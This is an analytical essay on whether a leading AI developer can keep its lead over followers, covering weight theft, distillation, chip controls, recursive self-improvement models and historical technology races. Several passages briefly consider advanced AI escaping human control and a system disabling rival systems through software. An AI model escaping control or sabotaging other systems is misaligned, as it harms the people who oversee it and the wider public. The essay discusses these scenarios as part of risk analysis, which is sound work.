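Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights. He cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state, and would probably need government help. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and can't learn from the weights alone how to build the next one. Even if a theft erases the lead, the leader can pull ahead again unless the thief still has access.

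A follower can also wait, because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach as methods and chips improve. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). No company can stop this fall in costs. But the leader can spend the same savings on a stronger model, so falling costs limit how far behind followers are in time without necessarily narrowing the gap in ability.

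### Computing power

Even with all these channels, a follower still needs chips for experiments, training and serving customers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks the laboratory's advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

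How close distillation brings a follower to the leader depends on the follower's initial compute disadvantage. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to just over threefold, but a 3.5-fold disadvantage almost disappears. Epoch's tenfold figure came from two fairly small companies, and larger Chinese developers may be much closer. Even for them, distillation saves compute only on abilities the teacher model already has, so it doesn't help them overtake the teacher.

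China is also short of very large sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than America's Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's to do the same work.

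American export controls maintain part of this gap. They cover the most advanced data-centre chips and some chipmaking machines, but they have had large holes. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad through the cloud until the US government moved against this in November 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk predicted that the new rule would slow Chinese AI. Smuggling also undermines the controls. US officials assert that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek named its training chips in its V3 report but not in its V4 report.

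Chinese chips have improved more at running models than at training the best ones. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and in December it reported that the newer Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode. This frees Nvidia chips for training. Even so, Epoch AI thought in April that the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It was much less sure about the longer term, because China may learn to make enough good chips itself.

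### Homegrown and borrowed capability

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) divides Chinese AI capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

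American companies and agencies can shrink the borrowed part of China's progress with better security, account checks and action against smugglers. That part would also grow more slowly if American developers slowed down, because there would be less new work to copy. Homegrown progress would continue in either case, and only measures that affect China's own inputs, such as controls on chipmaking machines or visas that attract its researchers, can affect it.

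Two followers could each be eight months behind the leader, though one copies everything and the other copies nothing. If the leader paused for a year, the copier would catch up and then stall, but the independent developer would overtake the leader. Because the measured lag is the same for both, tilmanr and Schaeffer think it is a poor guide to whether the United States can safely slow down. They give distillation particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and looks relatively fixable.

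The boundary between the two parts shifts over time. An ability that a Chinese company distilled from Claude last year may now be in an open Chinese model, where no American measure can remove it.

### What a determined leader could shut

A leader could stop publishing immediately, though this would somewhat hurt its reputation and recruitment. Keeping staff takes money, which the leading companies have. Protecting weights from a state would be slower and more disruptive, since strict security limits what a company's own researchers can open, copy and discuss. Parrack argues that deliberately slowing development would give companies time to put this protection in place.

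Security conflicts most directly with sales when a company tries to prevent distillation. The surest defence is to keep its best model in-house or sell it only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. The company can still use the model for its own research, so it gives up mostly revenue. Withholding the model also hides from followers the proof that an approach works. But if other American companies keep selling their best models, followers can distil those instead, and the company that withholds its model loses customers to them.

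No AI company can close the gap in export controls by itself, but a government can if it accepts lost sales for its chipmakers and pays to police smugglers and foreign data centres. Tighter controls also give China more reason to buy from Huawei, so they may protect a lead for the next few years but strengthen a competitor later.

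## How AI doing AI research could widen a lead

Secrecy and chip controls can at best preserve a lead, but a lead could also grow if the leader's AI speeds up AI research before the follower's AI can do the same. AI would do some of the research, the research would produce a better model, and that model would do the next round of research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

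The loop is now known as *recursive self-improvement*, but people disagree about how strong it must be to count. A note by two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists definitions ranging from any feedback at all to AI that improves itself without human help. The weakest kind already exists, since AI writes much of the code for new AI. A developer's lead depends more on whether the feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

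### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) represents losses from parallel work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

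Once AI does all the research, the workforce, L, is the number of AI researchers the developer's chips can run. It equals C × A, where C is compute and A is software quality. Doubling software quality doubles the workforce without any new chips, but it also uses up the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is larger.

The parameter *r* expresses this balance. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. In the equation above, r equals λ/β. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

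Suppose r is 1.2 and parallel work causes no losses. Doubling software quality then takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times the cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes only 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. Small differences in r add up, as this example with a first doubling of six months shows:

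| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 10 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Seventh doubling | 17 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Thirteenth doubling | 48 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, because some limit would stop the process first. The acceleration is also fairly gentle at the start, since software has to become 64 times as good before the doubling time halves. Losses from parallel work make it gentler still. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before.

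The equation covers only efficiency, so it describes a growing number of AI researchers who never get smarter. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound because AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

### What a speed-up does to a lead

If a developer with a four-month lead automates its research and makes it run ten times as fast, it will have made 40 months of ordinary progress by the time the follower reaches the same point. Ord thinks a wider gap of this kind would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

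Suppose a developer with a four-month lead automates its research and makes it ten times as fast. If the follower does the same four months later, it will by then be 40 months of ordinary progress behind, but it can cover that distance in four months. The capability gap has grown tenfold while the lead time is still four months, just as the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars on a motorway ramp grows as they speed up, but the time between them doesn't. Lead time grows only if the follower can't automate its research to the same degree, perhaps because it has too few chips. If the follower stayed at the old pace, it would be 112 months of ordinary progress behind one year after the leader sped up.

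The gap may also close again. Suppose software can't improve beyond a ceiling, which lies 100 months of ordinary progress past the point where automation began:

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

(Progress and gap are in months of progress at the old pace.)

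The gap stays at its widest for only six months and disappears four months later. A leader that wanted a lasting advantage would have to use its better AI to get one before the gap closes. A follower that stole the leader's weights could close the gap even sooner.

The follower catches up completely only if both developers face the same ceiling, and they may not. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best algorithms that can run on a given kind of chip, a lack of training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. The developer with more chips stays ahead if compute sets the ceiling, but the follower could end up ahead if flaws in the starting AI set it.

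### How short the loop can get

Ord argues that the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the *generation time*, matters more than most models imply. He illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, at most 48 rounds fit into four years, and progress stays finite however much each round adds.

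How long each round of AI self-improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Within seconds, an AI can rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but it will probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself changes. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as machines take over from people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

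How long each new generation of AI takes to develop also affects how much a lead is worth. A developer with a four-month lead is one generation ahead if each generation takes four months, but about 17 generations ahead if each takes a week.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that once AI automates the research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (r could be above 1).

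Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, their equivalent of r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They get about 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. The true value could be much higher or lower. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when gains from every stage of development are counted, which would make r about 2.1. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before, the same gains in efficiency imply a lower r.

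Even an r above 1 guarantees acceleration only if AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling software quality less than doubles the effective workforce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research a laboratory gets done for each point its model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

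The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. The best Claude model in the calculation scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent.

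Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining, especially as staff very likely overestimated their gains. But they think the return per point is rising. Their conclusion also depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate. Sytsma's RAND model of economic dominance draws on estimates of this kind, so much of this uncertainty applies to it too.

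### Limited chips and slow experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers still needs chips to test their ideas. If experiments and research labour can partly replace each other, extra AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments. Otherwise, most of the extra researchers have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether such substitution is possible using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave conflicting answers.

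Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model between these cases, in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. The rate at which algorithms improve is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making them improve ten times as fast with the same chips takes a hundred times as much labour. The tenfold speed-up in the example of the four-month lead would therefore require very capable AI researchers, or very many of them.

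Training a large model from scratch can also take months. Eth and Davidson treat this and the computing power needed for experiments as the two main bottlenecks, but they think developers could work around both. For instance, better algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster and reduce the computing power they need, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. Ord accepts that this could shorten the loop for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

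Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, AI systems doing research could invent excellent algorithms that were of little use until the laboratory bought more chips. But researchers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work without larger training runs.

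If compute is the main bottleneck, automating AI research helps the developers with the most chips. That would favour the United States over China, but it would give American companies with similar amounts of compute much less of an advantage over one another.

### Harder ideas and uneven progress

Another common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Research productivity has fallen in many industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, so each further improvement takes more work. The growth equation already accounts for this through β. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each step takes more effort, if people or machines get more work done in the same time and share their results. So the objection holds only if ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, that is, if r is below 1.

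AI may speed up only some kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with a fruit harvest, and several prominent researchers say that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, then even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Similarly, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think such limits will probably produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then slows until AI learns to help with the remaining parts.

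A spurt might still last long enough to widen a lead, but perhaps only in certain fields. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. A leader might get far ahead at designing algorithms while barely improving at work whose results are hard to judge or slow to arrive. A large lead on coding tests therefore wouldn't necessarily give it much more economic or military power. But an AI that was very good at research might discover a way for models to learn new tasks from far less data, which would extend its progress to many other fields.

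Even full automation of AI research might not bring the largest speed-ups quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an explosion.

None of these objections is decisive. The two METR researchers, who also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, expect friction to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, but they say nobody knows when.

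### How much research AI already does

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since Claude writes much of the code and more code isn't necessarily better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

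In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also does not measure how much Claude sped up the research, since Claude might lead work that people would have done just as quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). A few months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast, particularly if AI takes over the easiest projects first.

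### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

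The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too.

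Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In August it published a document saying that AI had sped up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

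If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Because experiments also need chips, she squares that number and estimates that researchers must be working about four to nine times as fast. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because months of faster progress have also used up easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

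METR's estimate of the current pace can't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. Giving AI a larger share of the work speeds up research even if r is below 1, but that source of acceleration ends when AI does all the work. After that, progress keeps speeding up only if r is above 1.

Doubling the pace of research would also widen a lead much less than the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example. A four-month lead would amount to eight months of ordinary progress if the rival were still working at the old pace. Rivals may be speeding up as well. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week, so however much AI was helping Anthropic's research, it hadn't given the company a lasting lead in public models.

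### Google's reports and the new forecasts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

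If both companies' accounts are right, AI-assisted research may have begun to separate the leading laboratories. Anthropic would be speeding up while Google stayed at its old pace, and under those conditions lead time can grow as well as the capability gap. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Google may have sped up since its October report, or he may have been using the term more loosely. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but this one makes it harder to assume that recursive self-improvement has not started at Google.

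Forecasters have reacted strongly to the evidence from Anthropic. In August 2025 METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, a measure that combines chips with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median forecaster at 8 per cent. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

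The main evidence for the forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so they don't provide much independent support for the claim that the feedback loop from AI doing AI research is strong. They do suggest that companies' leads in 2027 could matter more than earlier leads, if some developers automate their research months before others.

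## Whether today's catch-up predicts what happens after transformative AI

If some developers automate their research months before others, past lags may be a poor guide to future ones. There is also little evidence about past lags. Chinese developers took between eight and 14 months to match four leading American models, all released between 2023 and 2025, when people still did most AI research. Forecasting from these lags means assuming that whatever kept followers close will continue to do so.

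### What keeps followers close

Leaders now sell most of what they build, so followers can train on the products' outputs and see which ideas work. Leaders may stop selling models that are good at AI research, because such a model might be worth more to its developer than to any customer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to keep such systems in-house, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

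Followers also learn from people who change employers. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know how the newest model works, so departing employees will take less knowledge with them. Losing this source would matter most among American companies, which poach one another's staff.

Theft will probably remain possible for longer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand top-priority attacks by well-resourced states. By the usual estimate, AI companies are at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four or five. A stolen model would also be worth more than one stolen today, because the thief could use it to do AI research.

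A shortage of chips may hurt followers more in future than it does now. Today a company with little compute can still hire brilliant people, and Epoch AI credits such companies with using their chips more efficiently. But automated researchers need chips to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers of the same quality, and they would compete with its experiments for those chips.

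However, catching up may remain cheaper than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding compute and data. If each step forward costs more than the last, a leader spends heavily for a small gain that a follower can later copy. Followers would lose some of this advantage if AI kept finding more efficient algorithms, because algorithmic progress might not have the same diminishing returns.

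### The case for continuity

The simplest reason to expect short lags to continue is that followers will automate their research too. A company eight months behind would get automated researchers about eight months after the leader, or sooner if it stole the leader's model or downloaded an open one. Even Chan and colleagues, who worry that an intelligence explosion would concentrate power, accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

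In Grace's discussion of Bostrom, Christiano argued more generally that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. The group also tends to sell or lease its technology, which becomes more useful as people deploy it more widely. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI would be unusual.

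Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a leader would need to be a long way ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They number the stages of AI development as capability levels, CL-1, CL-2 and so on. Very advanced AI could dominate today's AI without dominating a rival one level behind, so the leader might need to reach CL-30 while its competitors were still at CL-15. People who want to race seem to imagine instead that at some level, CL-N, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at CL-(N−1).

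The argument reveals a gap in the case for racing, since a superintelligence that could defeat today's armies might not defeat a slightly weaker superintelligence. But it doesn't account for how many levels a developer can advance during a given lead. If each level takes four months, a developer with an eight-month lead is two levels ahead. To be 15 levels ahead with the same lead, it would have to reach a new level about every 16 days. Short lags are therefore somewhat reassuring if progress continues at roughly the current pace, but much less so in an intelligence explosion.

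Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no company or country would hold a decisive advantage. That is a good reason to doubt that the first developer would end up in charge, but not a reason to expect the follower to stay close, because the leader's AI could escape control and still be far stronger than any rival's.

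### The case for a break

Even if followers stay eight months behind, that gap could come to represent far more progress. Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r*, the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, an eight-month lag would equal almost seven years of progress at today's rate.

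Bostrom gives an example in which AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence and the follower is six months behind. The leader takes nine months to reach the point where AI drives most of the progress, and then only three more to reach superintelligence. The follower is then still three months short of the point where AI drives most of its progress. The lag is still six months, but for those six months only the leader has superintelligence.

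Whether a six-month lead is enough depends on what the leader can do in that time. *The polarity problem*, a draft about whether one AI system or several would end up in control, compares how quickly the first system gains power with how long the next one takes to appear. A system that could disable its rivals through software in a few weeks might not need a longer lead, but one that first had to build factories probably would.

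The break from today's pattern would be sharper if automation also closed off the ways followers catch up. The leader would then make more progress each month while revealing less of it. Today's record offers little evidence about that combination, because leading companies have been selling their best models and hiring one another's researchers throughout.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

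Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if progress is gradual, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that one project will be able to gain a decisive advantage. He was responding to the objection that a project could pull ahead of everyone only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

In his model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them. Every project can use its own hoard and everything published. Suppose nine projects each find 10 ideas a year and publish them all, while a tenth finds 12 and publishes none. After three years, each of the nine knows 270 ideas and the tenth knows 306, though it made less than an eighth of the discoveries.

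A developer that hoards its technology has to keep it secret and cover its costs. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that wouldn't speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States. England failed to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution within its borders, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. As for costs, DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

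Rivals might respond to a project that hoards its research by pooling their own and shutting the hoarder out. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another single project, which could gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo himself gave the most damaging reply when he realised that a lead measured in time shrinks as everyone speeds up. In the example above, the nine companies publish 90 ideas a year between them, so the hoarder's 36 extra ideas give it a lead of almost five months. If everyone started working ten times as fast, the same 36 ideas would give it a lead of about two weeks. The lead would then grow back by only 1.6 months a year, the same rate as before.

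A reader of Kokotajlo's later review offered a partial defence, arguing that if technology speeds up but leaking and spying do not, a project can hoard more ideas before anyone steals them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinkage. He still tentatively thought that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.

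His point about money holds up less well now. AI companies are investing more, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. DeepMind's losses in 2019 are weak evidence of whether a company could fund research on that scale without selling its best models. It could perhaps sell weaker models, but it would give up revenue. It could perhaps sell answers without revealing its methods, but followers could still train their own models on those answers. A government that funded the research through taxes would face less pressure to sell.

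The argument is strongest when one company does a large share of the important research and publishes little of it. The AI industry of 2026 does not fit this description well, because several companies are close to the frontier and the leader keeps changing. It would fit better if one of them automated its research well before the others.

### Lags in earlier technology races

Bostrom looked for evidence in strategically important technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union pursued. These are his approximate gaps between the leader and the nearest follower:

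| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

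Half of these gaps were four months or less and half were three years or more. Some depend on what counts as the same technology. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb is consistent with counting to the Soviet test of a two-stage weapon in November 1955. The Soviet Union had tested a simpler device in August 1953, and counting to that test would cut the gap to nine months.

Neither country turned any of these leads into lasting control of the other, which is some evidence that today's pattern of catch-up would continue after transformative AI. But none of these technologies could speed up its own development. Having a ballistic missile didn't give a country thousands of new missile designers. The table shows how quickly a determined rival catches up under ordinary conditions. AI developers have caught up within the same range of times, but the table can't show whether automated research would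 change that.

Kokotajlo later asked people for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, leaving out niches where nobody else wanted to compete. Suggestions included Google's search engine and Xerox's PARC laboratory, which in the 1970s and early 1980s developed Ethernet, the computer desktop and much else that later became standard. PARC's advantage faded when manufacturers made so many personal computers that anyone could buy good equipment. Another person warned that a long lead can be hard to tell from work on something others don't value. By one count, NASA was 50 years ahead of everyone at landing people on the Moon, but largely because few others thought it worth doing. These examples show that long leads happen, but not how often, because they came from an informal request for successes.

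Tables of lags leave out everyone who never caught up. Of the 34 countries that tried to get a nuclear bomb, 9 succeeded, according to *Some examples of technology timelines*. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, but only the United States had one when the war ended (Ord 2022). An average lag for the successful countries would make catching up look much easier than it was. Measured lags in AI have a similar bias, since they follow whichever Chinese model is best at the time and ignore the companies that fell behind. That is reasonable for judging whether anyone will keep up with the leader, but it overstates any particular company's chances.

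Secret leads are missing too. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, years before academics independently discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Someone listing technological leads in 1980 could not have known to include this one. If AI companies keep their best research systems to themselves, the leads that matter most may be just as hard for outsiders to see.

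### Signs that a break has begun

The clearest sign that the current pattern of catch-up was ending would be followers taking longer to match each new model as AI did more of the leader's research. If Chinese companies needed 15 months to match the best American model of 2027, instead of the recent eight or nine, that would be some evidence of such a change, but tighter chip controls or better defences against distillation could also explain the delay. Lags among American companies with similar amounts of compute would help to separate these explanations, because chip controls hardly affect competition between them. If one of these companies took the lead and kept it, automated research would be a more likely cause.

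A steady time lag between developers wouldn't rule out a break from today's pattern of catch-up, because the capability gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Analysts would therefore also need to track how fast each developer improves.

The share of its research that a company has automated is a weaker sign. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace as research gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces with a given amount of compute. Two companies could automate the same share of tasks and get very different amounts of research done. In that paper's simulations, a software-driven intelligence explosion occurs in 49 per cent of draws, which is roughly even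 odds.

The best evidence of the leader's position is inside the companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public usually learns what a model can do around the time of its release, and that it is unclear whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly as released ones. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. If the gap between internal use and announcement grows, public benchmarks will increasingly understate the leader's position.

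Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard measures to officials and outside auditors. These would include AI's share of research contributions, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and spending on human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Without such reports, outsiders might first notice a break in the pattern of catch-up when a company released a model that its rivals couldn't match in the usual time. By then, the company could have been using that model for its own research for months.

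## Whether the first company would keep the profits

If no rival could match a company's AI for several months, the company could charge a high price for it, but it might lose its customers once rivals caught up. Business researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s and call the benefit of entering a market early *first-mover advantage*.

### How pioneers hold a market and how followers take it

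*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research and found three main ways for a pioneer to stay ahead. It can keep a technological lead, through patents or by learning from experience. It can buy up scarce assets before rivals need them. Its customers may also stay because switching suppliers takes time and money. A later encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

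Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's inventions, sell to customers who already understand the product, and wait to see which design works best. A new technology can also let them enter the market while the pioneer is still committed to the old one. Lieberman notes that a technological lead is hard to keep when progress is fast, because rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer.

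Progress in AI is very fast, and neither patents nor secrecy has kept rivals from matching new models within months. Network effects are also weak, since a chatbot doesn't become more useful to one person because a million others use it. These effects could grow if other companies built tools that worked with only one developer's models. A developer can learn from how customers use its models, but its main rivals also have plenty of customers to learn from.

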